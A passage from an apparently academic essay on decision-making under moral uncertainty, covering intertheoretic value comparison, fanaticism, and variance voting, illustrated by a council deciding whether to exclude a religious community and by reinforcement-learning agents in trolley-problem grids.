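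Suppose a community would use its share to carry out Hedden's population policy, which raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness from its original level, a. Total utilitarianism favours including the community and average utilitarianism favours excluding it. Wrongly excluding the community loses 6 billion × a in total happiness, while wrongly including it lowers the average by a/2, which is worth N × a/2 in units of the total. The cost ratio is therefore 12 billion divided by N.

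| Population at which we match the theories | Cost ratio r | Exclusion threshold (credence in average utilitarianism) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion | 0.9999999999 |
| 6 billion | 2 | 0.67 |
| 24 billion | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10^100 | about 10^−90 | about 10^−90 |

Matching the theories on a one-person world gives Hedden's original figure, and total utilitarianism then wins nearly every decision of this kind. Matching them on a world of 10^100 people makes average utilitarianism win instead. Using the actual population, which seems a sensible compromise, still leaves a choice because the policy changes the population. Using the population after the policy instead of the one before it moves the threshold from two thirds to one third. MacAskill and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could pick a population size non-arbitrarily. Hedden concluded that no choice of units would help, because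 for a given fall in average happiness, average utilitarianism dominates when the population increase is small and total utilitarianism dominates when it is large.

John Broome used the same two theories in *Climate Matters* (2012) to illustrate his claim that comparisons between theories of value are almost always impossible. If he is right, most disagreements about exclusion have no cost ratio. But one pair that is hard to compare doesn't show that most pairs are, and the theories in some disagreements seem much easier to compare.

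### Classes of comparable theories

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), Tarsney describes Clara, who is sure that we should bring about as much good as possible and that pleasure is good, but is unsure whether beauty is good too. On the theory that values both, a certain amount of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure. Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, so she can use it as her unit on both theories. An option's expected value is then the pleasure it produces, plus the beauty it produces multiplied by her credence that beauty is good.

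Hudson defended scepticism with a case that looks harder. An agent has a credence of 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realisation is. One act produces 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realisation, while another produces 9 and 30. Hudson thought the agent could not compare one unit of pleasure with 28 of self-realisation, because she is certain that one of the two goods is worthless. On Tarsney's approach, she could compare them if she had some credence in a theory that values both. Suppose she moves 0.1 of her credence from the pleasure-only theory to one on which a unit of pleasure is worth ten of self-realisation. Choosing the second act loses one unit of pleasure, which matters with probability 0.6, and gains 28 units of self-realisation, which are equivalent to 2.8 of pleasure and matter with probability 0.5. The expected gain of 1.4 exceeds the expected loss of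 0.6.

A bridging theory would supply the same exchange rate even if the agent's credence in it were only 0.001. There may also be several bridging theories, and they may imply conflicting rates. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who divides her credence among three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory that recognises it, then a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids this contradiction by requiring anyone who holds such views to have some belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes she must have beliefs about how the theories compare, which the sceptic denies.

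Tarsney uses the term "comparability class" for a group of theories with enough in common to allow comparisons. He argues that a few clear cases are enough to refute the view that nobody should ever hedge between moral theories, though he does not claim that such classes are large or numerous.

Theories in a class may be only roughly comparable. In one of Tarsney's examples, Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to people below some threshold of well-being. It may be unclear whether the second theory gives extra weight to the badly off or less weight to everyone else, but she can assume that the interests of the badly off count between one and two times as much under it as under utilitarianism. Such a narrow range is useful because, if k were between 1 and 2 in the running example, Restrict would be the best option at every such rate for any p between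 0.56 and 0.71.

Some classes of theories settle the threshold without a cost ratio. Tarsney considers absolutist theories on which a prohibition applies whenever a person thinks it more likely than not that her act would violate it. Someone unsure which of two such theories is true can treat moral doubt the same way as factual doubt. Suppose all the council's members accept an absolute ban on handing children over to groups that indoctrinate them, and disagree only about whether the priests' teaching counts as indoctrination. They should exclude the community if their credence that the teaching is indoctrination is above 0.5, however bad either error would be.

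The disagreements about value systems that are easiest to place within one class are those in which one theory extends a concern that the other already has. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of two utilitarian theories, one of which counts only humans and the other all sentient creatures. It is natural to suppose that a human life is worth the same on both. T1 and T2 could be related in a similar way. Suppose that adults' living by their own convictions has the same value on both theories, and that on T2 it also matters whether children can choose their convictions. Including the community is then worth 10 for its adults' sake on either theory. If the harm to its children counts for 20 on T2, including the community is 10 better than excluding it on T1 and 10 worse on T2. These differences are equal and in the same unit, so r is 1.

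T2 could also rest on the view that convictions instilled in childhood deserve no respect, even in adults. The adults' freedom would then have no value on T2, and the council would have to look for common ground elsewhere. Sepielli once suggested that paradigm cases of acceptable and heinous acts might define a unit for all theories, as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that moral theories disagree too much for this. For example, an ethical egoist, who thinks each person should pursue only their own good, and a utilitarian would disagree greatly about the size of the gap between listening to music and killing for fun.

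To compare the two errors, the council needs some overlap between the moral theories for and against including the priests, but it doesn't have to share the priests' values. If the case for inclusion rests on the freedom of the community's adults, the council has a good chance of finding a shared unit. The chance is much lower if the case rests on some credence that the priests' doctrine is true, because under that doctrine torture and schooling may matter very little compared with the fate of a soul. For disagreements between classes of theories, Tarsney tentatively suggests that people may have to go with their best guess. With two options, this again gives the council a threshold of 0.5.

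### Theories that differ only in how much is at stake

MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale, which would allow comparisons even between theories with nothing in common. Their argument begins with a woman who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' because of her relationship to them. She now thinks that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could have reached this view by deciding that relationships add no value, in which case her family matters less than she thought, or by deciding that she should regard everyone as kin, in which case strangers matter more than she thought. Either way she would rank all options and gambles in the same order, but more is at stake if everyone is kin. MacAskill and colleagues call the second view an amplified version of the first.

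If amplified theories are possible, a theory is more than its ranking, and multiplying T1's row by 1,000 gives a different theory rather than the same one in new units. MacAskill and colleagues explain this by analogy with mass. If an object's mass consisted only in how it compares with other objects, a universe in which everything was twice as massive would be identical to ours. If each object has its mass in itself, the two universes differ. They argue that each option likewise has its choiceworthiness in itself. Moral theories can then differ on how much choiceworthiness an option has, just as physical theories can differ on an object's mass.

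On this account, T1 is a family of theories, one for each degree of amplification, and the council's question about the exchange rate becomes how likely each theory is. MacAskill and colleagues think we should judge this much as we judge other ethical questions, by considering cases and theoretical arguments. For example, a prioritarian theory is implausible if it makes a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country worth a million times as much as utilitarianism does. The reasons for changing one's mind can also help. A woman who gave up favouring her family because she wanted a simpler theory should probably conclude that relationships add no value.

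This explains what r means but not how large it is. People can easily reject a factor of a million when both theories are about years of healthy life, but they have no such intuitions about T1 and T2 if the theories share nothing. The proposal also depends on a disputed view of quantities. MacAskill and colleagues concede that theories tied to the rival view, which treats only comparisons between options as fundamental, may not be comparable with the others.

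Ross suggested a different universal scale, inferred from judgements about what an uncertain person should do. If a council with a credence of 0.1 in T2 clearly ought to exclude the community, then r can be at most 1/9. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Broome endorsed this view in correspondence in 2013, so he was not sceptical about every way of making comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues object that the view gets the explanation the wrong way round, since we judge what the person should do partly by comparing the stakes. The method also can't help a council that needs r to decide when to exclude.

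### When the exchange rate is itself uncertain

Spreading credence over several exchange rates creates a further difficulty, because the exclusion threshold then depends on which theory's unit is used, even when the council's beliefs stay the same. Suppose the council thinks a wrongful exclusion is equally likely to be ten times as bad as a wrongful inclusion or a tenth as bad. In T2's unit, a wrongful inclusion has a badness of 1, so a wrongful exclusion has a badness of either 10 or 0.1. The average is 5.05, which makes the exclusion threshold 5.05/6.05, or 0.83. In T1's unit, a wrongful exclusion has a badness of 1, so a wrongful inclusion has a badness of either 0.1 or 10, which also averages 5.05. This makes r 1/5.05, or about 0.2, and the threshold 0.17.

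The contradiction resembles the two-envelopes paradox. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it, so swapping seems to gain you 25% on average. But once you have swapped, the same reasoning implies that you should swap back.

Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, describes a moral version of the two envelopes problem. In his example, we can spare either one human or two elephants some pain, and a human has four times as many neurons as an elephant. We think there is a 50% chance that all individuals matter equally and a 50% chance that they matter in proportion to their number of neurons. The two elephants therefore matter either twice as much as the human or half as much, which averages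 to 1.25 times as much, so we should help the elephants. But the human also matters either half as much as the two elephants or twice as much, so by the same reasoning we should help the human.

Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose happiness is a certain kind of neural firing, which scientists have measured in humans but not in elephants. If the human's happiness is 1 and the elephants' is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the elephants come out ahead by 0.25 on average, whichever option we start from. When the uncertainty is moral, he thinks, there is no such measured quantity to set the scale. Multiplying the neuron-based theory's values by 1,000 changes the averages to 500.5 for helping the human and 251 for helping the elephants, putting the human ahead. He concludes that any such average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and prefers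 to let the competing views bargain.

Later writers on animal welfare have replied that much of this uncertainty is factual. Some propose using human experience as the unit, because we know it directly and rival theories of consciousness are attempts to explain the same experiences. This common-ground claim is fairly plausible for theories of consciousness but less plausible for T1 and T2, because we can know what an experience is like without knowing how much it matters morally.

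If the council does have a common scale, it can avoid the contradiction by averaging costs rather than ratios. It should divide the expected cost of a wrongful exclusion if T1 is true by the expected cost of a wrongful inclusion if T2 is true. If it knows T2's cost and is unsure about T1's, r is 5.05. If it knows T1's cost and is unsure about T2's, r is about 0.2. If it is unsure about both, and the costs of exclusion and inclusion are equally likely to be 10 and 1 or 1 and 10, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Depending on how the uncertainty divides between the two theories, r could be anything from 0.1 to 10.

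The council therefore needs to know which theory's stakes it is unsure about, as well as its credences about the ratio. If T2's cost were known to be 1, the expected cost on T1 would be 5.05, so it would be a mistake to use the geometric mean of the two possible ratios, even though that mean is 1 in either unit.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Even when two theories share an obvious unit, r can be extreme. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism with a version that counts only people who already exist. An existing person has the same value on both theories, but MacAskill and colleagues put the number of existing people at 7 billion and the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more. Suppose that total utilitarianism favours including a community, that the other theory favours excluding it, and that the decision matters equally to each person who counts.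 Then r is over 1,000 and the threshold is above 0.999.

They accept results like this because they think a moral theory with more at stake should have more weight, just as a factual hypothesis should. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to reply that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seemed, because otherwise his hypothesis would dominate the decision.

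The stakes under a moral theory can be arbitrarily high. This can lead to fanaticism, where a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false determines their decision because its stakes are so large. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true, and on utilitarianism lying is better by 9.99 lives. Suppose he also has a credence of 0.0001% in a near-absolutist theory on which a lie is as bad as twenty million deaths. The expected loss from lying is then 20 lives, so Doug should tell the truth and let ten people die. In their original version, his credence in absolutism is 1% and a lie is infinitely bad, so he should tell the truth however small that credence is, as long as it is above zero.

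The council would be in the same position if it had any credence that excluding any people from the future is infinitely wrong, and its threshold would be 1. If it also had some credence that including an unacceptable value system is infinitely wrong, both expected costs would be infinite and r would be undefined.

Ross considered accepting the fanatical conclusion, or saying that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in the theories that lead to it. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. No evidence could change the mind of someone with zero credence in absolutism, and infinitesimal credences seem overconfident when serious philosophers have defended absolutist views. Their main reply is that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty, for instance about whether there is an infinitely good heaven, and that the best solution to that problem will probably also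 work for moral uncertainty.

Some decision theorists avoid fanaticism by limiting how good or bad anything can be for a given person. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that this solution will carry over to moral theories, because total utilitarianism has no such limit, and someone with any credence in it can't assume that every moral theory has one. Baker also considers replacing ordinary infinity with surreal numbers, which allow one infinite quantity to be larger than another. This can make the expected values well defined, but infinite stakes still outweigh all finite ones.

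MacAskill and colleagues also note that absolutism outweighs utilitarianism partly because of the common ground we choose. Doug's calculation assumes that saving a life has the same value on both theories, which makes lying infinitely worse on absolutism. If we assume instead that lying is equally bad on both, saving a life is infinitely more valuable on utilitarianism, and Doug should lie. They find this second comparison less natural but think Doug should give it some credence. Even if that credence is only a small fraction of his credence in absolutism, lying becomes the better choice. This gives the intuitive answer, but only by making the stakes infinite on one version of utilitarianism as well.

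Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, change the decision rule instead. They imagine a firefighting robot that can enter one of two rooms. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, under which the left room has a value of −1 and the right room −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory, under which the values are −10,000 and −1,000. The expected value is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a robot that maximizes expected value enters the right room, even though the left is better under the theory that is 99% likely to be true.

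Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism formally in terms of dominant groups of theories. A group is dominant if the full set of theories produces the same ranking of options as that group would alone, and the remaining theories would have produced a different one. A rule is fanatical at a given level of credence, such as 0.1, if for any starting set of theories and options we can add a dominant group of theories whose combined credence is no higher than that level. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small.

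They propose two alternatives, a trimmed mean and a median. The trimmed mean sets aside the theories that give an option its highest and lowest values, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. Trimming 10% at each end prevents fanaticism at levels up to 0.1 but not above. For a council choosing between Include and Exclude, it keeps the exclusion threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, although a theory with a credence of 0.11 and infinite stakes would still determine the decision. The median rule ranks options by their credence-weighted median value and is not fanatical at any level below 0.5. However, it ignores every other theory once one has more than half the credence, so with only T1 and T2 the exclusion threshold is 0.5 whatever the cost ratio.

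Neither rule removes the need for a common scale. Szabo and colleagues assume that all the theories' values are already on a single scale with a shared zero, which their rules need because they sort the values that different theories give to the same option. For example, if the council divides its credence equally among three theories, which value Include at 10, 0 and 4 and Exclude at 0, 10 and 3, the medians are 4 and 3, so Include wins. If 20 is added to both of the first theory's values, the difference between them stays the same. The median for Include is still 4, but the median for Exclude rises to 10, so Exclude wins. The same change would not affect the difference in expected choiceworthiness between the options. The median therefore requires comparing levels of value across theories, which the cost ratio does not.

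## Variance voting: giving each theory equal influence, 2013 to 2022

Variance measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. To calculate it, we find how far each option's value is from the average, square those distances, and average the squares. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a geometric argument for equalising variance in an unpublished note of 2013. MacAskill (2014) devoted a chapter of *Normative Uncertainty* to the method, calling it "variance voting".

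The council would divide each theory's values by their standard deviation and then choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. On T1, the values 10, 5 and 0 average 5. Their squared distances from the average are 25, 0 and 25, so the variance is 16.67 and the standard deviation is 4.08. On T2, the values 0, 8 and 10 average 6. The squared distances are 36, 4 and 16, so the variance is 18.67 and the standard deviation is 4.32. Since 4.08 units of T1 count the same as 4.32 units of T2, the exchange rate k is 1.06. Restrict becomes the best option at p = 0.40 and Exclude at p = 0.73.

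Lockhart's rule gave 0.38 and 0.71, so the change of method hardly matters here. It matters more when the theories spread value differently across options. Sophie's absolutist theory classes every action as either permitted or forbidden. If half of all possible options are forbidden, the difference between permitted and forbidden is two standard deviations. On her bounded utilitarianism, most options are close together in value, so the difference between the worst possible outcome and the best is many standard deviations. Equalising the standard deviations therefore gives absolutism much less influence than equalising the ranges did.

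Variance voting does not guarantee that Sophie may lie to the murderer. Suppose again that lying saves four lives and that her credence in absolutism is 1%. The expected loss from lying is 0.01 × 2, or 0.02 standard deviations. The expected gain is 0.99 × 4 lives, divided by the standard deviation of utilitarian value. The gain is larger only if that standard deviation is below about 200 lives. If one option in a hundred is forbidden, lying is about ten standard deviations worse on the absolutist theory, and the utilitarian standard deviation must be below about 40 lives. Her decision therefore depends on which options we count and how heavily we weight them.

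### Influence as distance from indifference

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends variance voting with a principle of equal say, on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. Examples like Sophie's count against equalising ranges, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that these examples do not single out variance from other measures of spread, so they try to make "equal influence" precise.

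One of their two attempts starts from an indifferent theory, on which all options are equally choiceworthy. Such a theory never affects a decision. If the council divided T1's row by a million, T1 would be almost indifferent and would also have almost no effect. This suggests measuring a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory.

The distance is literal if we treat a theory's values as coordinates. With three options, T1 is the point (10, 5, 0) in three-dimensional space, and the indifferent theories form the line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The nearest point on that line has the theory's average value in every position. For T1 this is (5, 5, 5), at a distance of √(25 + 0 + 25), or 7.07. For T2 it is (6, 6, 6), at a distance of √(36 + 4 + 16), or 7.48. These distances are the two standard deviations multiplied by √3, and with n options the factor is √n.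 The published proof omits this factor, which doesn't affect the result because it is the same for every theory. Giving the theories equal distances from the line therefore gives them equal variance.

The argument relies on straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, equal influence means equalising the average deviation from the median option. If we take only the largest difference along any coordinate, we get Lockhart's rule again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct, but they note in its favour that it treats all directions in the space alike. That property is mathematically attractive, but it is a weak reason to decide the fate of a religious community one way rather than another.

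### Influence as the power to change a decision

Their other attempt borrows from the study of elections, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the result if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. By analogy, a theory's power is the chance that a little extra credence in it would change the decision, given complete ignorance about how the remaining credence is spread.

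On T2, Restrict is better than Include by 8 units, so a small extra credence e in T2 moves the comparison between them by about 8e. This changes the decision only if Include was ahead by less than that, and for small e the chance of such a narrow lead is proportional to the 8-unit difference. Adding up the differences between every pair of options gives 8 + 2 + 10 = 20 for T2 and 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 for T1. If equal influence means an equal chance of changing the decision, we should equalise the average difference between pairs of options. The averages are already equal here, so k would be exactly 1.

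However, some changed decisions matter more than others. On utilitarianism, a right decision about a million deaths is far more important than one about a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to multiply the chance of changing a decision by how much better the new choice is on the theory. The improvement is the same difference that determined the chance, so each difference is squared. The totals are 64 + 4 + 100 = 168 for T2 and 25 + 25 + 100 = 150 for T1. These totals are proportional to the variances, and the square root of 168/150 is 1.06, the same rate that the geometric argument gave.

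Measuring influence by the size of an improvement risks circularity, because that size is in the theory's own units, and the method is supposed to determine how those units compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require that influence be measured on the same scale used to make decisions, and they prove that only equal variance satisfies this requirement for all theories.

The proof assumes a particular kind of ignorance, in which, for example, an option's chance of coming up in a decision does not depend on which other options come up with it. That is false of the council, which would rarely consider including a community without also having the option of excluding it. The assumption is like treating all voting patterns as equally likely, which is useful for judging whether a constitution is fair but does not describe any actual electorate.

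Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance is the best choice because it follows from the most natural version of both arguments, while each rival follows from a less natural version of one. This is a reasonable case for tentatively preferring variance, but it does not rule out the rivals. The table shows how much the exchange rate k depends on the choice, both for the original three options and with one option added.

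| Quantity equalised | Original options | Second version of Restrict | Second version of Exclude | Punishment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Average difference between pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Average deviation from the median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Range | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The choice of method makes little difference within any column. Adding the earlier proposal to punish the community's adherents, as the last column does, has a much larger effect. Under variance voting, this addition lowers the credence at which Exclude becomes best from 0.73 to 0.20, much as it did under Lockhart's rule.

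### Duplicate options and pairs of options

The middle columns of the table show a problem that range normalisation does not have. Suppose the council can require the outside schooling under Restrict to take place in the morning or in the afternoon, and nobody thinks the difference matters. Counting these as two options moves k from 1.06 to 1.09. This changes the exclusion threshold by less than 0.01, but it should not change it at all. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar example, in which two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2.

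Their solution is to give each option a size, which they picture as its share of the area covered by all possible options. When we divide Restrict into morning and afternoon versions, the two versions share its area, and the variance does not change. This assignment of sizes is called a measure. An option's size need not represent how likely the council is to choose it, or even to have it available.

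A measure makes no difference when a decision has only two options of equal size. The standard deviation is then half the difference between the options, so equalising standard deviations equalises the differences, and the cost ratio r is 1 whenever the theories disagree. Gustafsson notes that variance voting and Lockhart's rule coincide in such cases. Variance voting therefore fails the same test as Lockhart's rule, since it makes the ratio 1 whether the community would lose its whole share or a thousandth of it.

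### Normalising once for every decision

These failures arise from narrow normalisation, which rescales the theories separately for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad version. They would calculate the variance of each theory's values in every decision a person might face, take the average weighted by the prior probability of facing each decision, and rescale the theories so that their averages are equal. The exchange rate between theories would then be the same in every decision.

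Suppose the standard deviation, worked out this way, is 50 on T1 and 20 on T2. One unit of T1 is then worth 0.4 units of T2. When the community's whole share is at stake, r is 0.4 and the exclusion threshold with two options is 0.29. When a thousandth of a share is at stake, r is 0.0004 and the threshold is about 0.0004. A proposal to punish the adherents doesn't change these figures, because the calculation already included such possibilities.

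Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this ability to recognise different stakes the more important advantage of broad normalisation. The other advantage is that it avoids the cyclical recommendations that every narrow method can produce, because ranking options by expected choiceworthiness on a single fixed scale cannot produce a cycle.

Two of the article's three authors also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year, which tentatively recommends narrow methods instead. MacAskill and colleagues think these methods are better because people can apply them without surveying every possible option. They also think narrow methods work better with theories on which some options are incomparable.

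They acknowledge that narrow variance voting violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing options nobody should choose doesn't change which of the others are best. For example, withdrawing the punishment proposal switches an evenly split council from Exclude to Restrict.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt the two main arguments for the principle. One is that people who violate it can be exploited through a series of trades, each of which they accept, that leaves them worse off. MacAskill and colleagues cite work by Arif Ahmed that disputes this, and Gustafsson replies that even minimal reasoning backwards from later choices to earlier ones defeats Ahmed's response. But even without an exploiter, narrow variance voting leads the council to the same poor pair of decisions as Lockhart's rule in the earlier example of two similar communities.

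The other argument is that violating the principle rewards tactical voting. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories are not agents and cannot misreport their rankings, and that a person who misrepresents a theory deceives only herself. This is true of an individual reflecting alone. But a council member who wants the community excluded doesn't have to misrepresent T1, because she can instead add the punishment proposal to the agenda and describe it honestly.

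### Variance voting in simulated agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried a version between narrow and broad. They trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people and someone can divert it towards one bystander. Every harm counted under the utilitarian theory, but only harms the agent caused counted under the deontological theory. The researchers chose the credences, and the agents did not revise them.

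Philosophers had mostly discussed variance voting for a single choice among complete options. An agent in a grid takes many small steps, and the value of a step depends on what the agent will do next. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore assigned each step the total choiceworthiness expected to follow from it on a given theory if the agent kept acting on the compromise between the theories. For each theory, they calculated the variance of these values among the steps available in each situation, averaged the variances over the situations the agent encountered, and used that average to rescale the theory.

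Because the scale stayed the same across situations, the stakes could affect the agent's choice. As the number of people in the trolley's path rose, the agent diverted it at lower credences in utilitarianism. In another grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing was best on the utilitarian theory and doing nothing was best on the deontological one. When the credences were fairly close, variance voting chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. A rival method, in which a separate learning program for each theory cast votes from a limited budget, almost never chose the compromise in that grid, because the program whose theory had more credence could impose its favourite option.

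Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" option that was by far the worst on both theories, valued at −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The extra option increased the spread of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, so the utilitarian objection to letting people die counted for less after rescaling.

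We can reproduce the effect in a single decision with their values. Suppose ten people are in the trolley's path. Diverting it is worth −1 on both theories, and doing nothing is worth −10 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. Without the doomsday option, variance voting diverts the trolley if the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding the doomsday option makes the standard deviation 138.9 for the utilitarian theory and 4.5 for the deontological one, which raises the required credence to 0.77.

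Deleting any option that is worse than another on every theory would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend this to harder cases. For example, if punishing the adherents were worth 10.01 on T2 instead of 10, it would be slightly better than plain exclusion on T2, so the council could not delete it. It would be the best option only if the credence in T2 were above 0.998, but it would still reduce k to 0.10.

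The experiments show how the rule behaves in practice, but they cannot show that its decisions are morally right, since the researchers supplied all the values. They also reveal a feedback loop. The scale depends on which situations the agent encounters, those situations depend on how the agent behaves, and its behavior depends on the scale. The loop settled in the main experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which it cannot.

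### Where the measure comes from

A council would face a similar loop if it weighted possible decisions by how likely it currently thought they were. Each choice it made and each fact it learned would change the weights, and therefore the exchange rate between T1 and T2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worry that someone could then be required to choose an option knowing that she would wish she had chosen another once she had done so. They propose using a person's fundamental prior instead, meaning the credences she starts from before taking any evidence into account, because these do not change over time.

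Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on her past priors. He also endorses Pivato's 2022 objection that advocates of variance voting give no independent motivation for the measure and add it only because their theory needs one. The second objection is a little harsh, since any method that looks beyond the available options has to decide how much each possibility counts, but this need is no reason to think that a particular measure is correct.

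The result depends heavily on which weighting the council uses. With just Include, Restrict and Exclude, giving nearly all the weight to Restrict and Exclude makes k close to 0.4, because those options differ by 5 on T1 and 2 on T2. Giving nearly all the weight to Include and Restrict makes k close to 1.6, because they differ by 5 and 8. Other weightings can produce any k in between, so the credence at which Exclude becomes the best option can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8. If punishing the adherents is also an option, putting enough weight on Exclude and punishment can push this credence almost to 0, because those two options differ greatly on T1 and not at all on T2.

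Two council members could therefore agree about everything each theory implies and have the same credence in each theory, but still arrive at different cost ratios because they started with different expectations about what choices people might face. Some philosophers think rationality determines which priors a person should have, in which case at least one of the members has made a mistake. Others think priors are just a fact about someone's psychology. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remain neutral on this. For groups, they reply that people with different probabilities cannot in general combine their preferences coherently anyway, so a group must adopt shared probabilities whether or not it uses variance. That is true, but a council could adopt a shared credence in T2 by discussing ethics, and it is much less clear what it should discuss to agree on the prior probability of every possible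 decision.

The measure also lets the method handle many theories that have no best or worst option. Gustafsson points out that the variance of total utilitarianism over all possible options is undefined if we just count them. With a measure, the variance can be finite if extreme options become improbable fast enough. If options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the variance is 2. But if the values double at each step while the probabilities halve, the variance is infinite, which leaves no finite number to divide by. MacAskill and colleagues claim only that the method works for many unbounded theories.

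Even a finite variance can depend mostly on remote possibilities. Suppose a theory's values have a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary options, and that one possible option in a million is worth a million. That option raises the variance to about a million and the standard deviation to about 1,000, so the theory has a thousandth of its former influence on ordinary decisions. This is the reverse of fanaticism, because a theory on which a few improbable futures are extremely valuable has hardly any influence until one of those futures is at stake. If T1 were such a theory, k would be very small and the council would exclude communities on slight suspicion. Whether the council should do so would depend on how quickly its prior probabilities decline for futures that nobody expects to bring about.

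The council could not work out these figures in practice, so it could not calculate the cost ratio that the broad version implies. The narrow version gives a ratio that anyone can calculate, but it changes with the agenda.

### What an equal-variance cost ratio would mean

Suppose the council overcame these difficulties and arrived at a ratio of 1.06. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways to interpret this result without committing to any.

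Normalisation could be read as a claim about how the theories really compare. A ratio of 1.06 would then mean that a wrongful exclusion, if T1 is true, is slightly worse than a wrongful inclusion, if T2 is true. This is what the council wanted to know, but it is the hardest interpretation to believe. Narrow normalisation can't show how the theories really compare because its rate, like that of Lockhart's rule, changes with the agenda. Broad normalisation gives a stable rate, but it implies that no theory can have more at stake overall than any other. For example, the only difference between utilitarianism for all sentient creatures and utilitarianism for humans is that the first also counts animals. Yet if values on the wider theory have three times the standard deviation, equal variance would make a human life count for only a third as much on it.

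MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by using variance only for theories that lack a common scale. They rescale theories that share a scale as a group, which preserves the comparisons between them. If the council also had some credence in a version of T2 on which all the losses are twice as large, rescaling the two versions together would keep the difference between them, which rescaling them separately would erase.

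Alternatively, the result could deliberately override a true comparison. Someone might accept that one theory has far more at stake but refuse to let it settle nearly every decision, perhaps to avoid fanaticism. The ratio would then limit a theory's influence rather than estimate costs. Following it could greatly increase expected moral costs. Suppose a wrongful exclusion is really 20 times as bad as a wrongful inclusion, but the council treats them as equally bad to give the theories equal say. If its credence in T2 is 0.75, it will exclude the community, at an expected cost of 0.25 × 20, or 5, although including the community would have an expected cost of only 0.75. The council would need a good reason to accept an expected cost nearly seven times as large as necessary, and it would have to say openly that it was not minimising expected moral costs.

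Finally, the result could stand in for a comparison that does not exist, which is how MacAskill and colleagues use variance voting. If there is no fact about whether T1's 10 units outweigh T2's, a ratio of 1.06 cannot be wrong about them, and it at least lets the council take both theories into account. Sepielli complains that narrow methods ignore differences in stakes, and MacAskill and colleagues reply that there are no such differences between incomparable theories. This reply works for a single decision, but it does not explain why the ratio should stay the same when the loss on T1 shrinks to a thousandth of its size and the loss on T2 doesn't. Each of those facts concerns only one theory, so it holds even if the theories are incomparable. On this interpretation, the council chooses its cost ratio rather than discovering it, as it does when Lockhart's rule is understood as a fair procedure.

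All three interpretations leave open why theories should have equal say. Sepielli objected to Lockhart that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. Someone may have too little credence in Kant's ethics, but once her credence is right, she does the theory no injustice if its stakes turn out to be low. MacAskill and colleagues agree when there is a fact about how the theories compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report that they disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare.

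Their better argument, which does not rely on fairness to theories, is that equal variance keeps a person from favouring a theory just by choosing a unit. Someone who matches average and total utilitarianism on a one-person world, as in Hedden's calculation, favours total utilitarianism in this way, and if the two theories are incomparable, she has no moral reason for her choice. Equal variance prevents this only to the extent that the measure itself is neutral, and the council's possible rates of 0.4 to 1.6 show that a choice of measure can also favour one side.

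Fairness clearly applies to the people who support the theories. Lockhart compared his rule to giving qualified voters equal votes however strongly they feel. A council whose members disagree might owe each of them an equal hearing. But that would be a reason to weight theories by how many members hold them, which may not match anyone's credence, and to let the members negotiate the outcome instead of calculating it from a formula.

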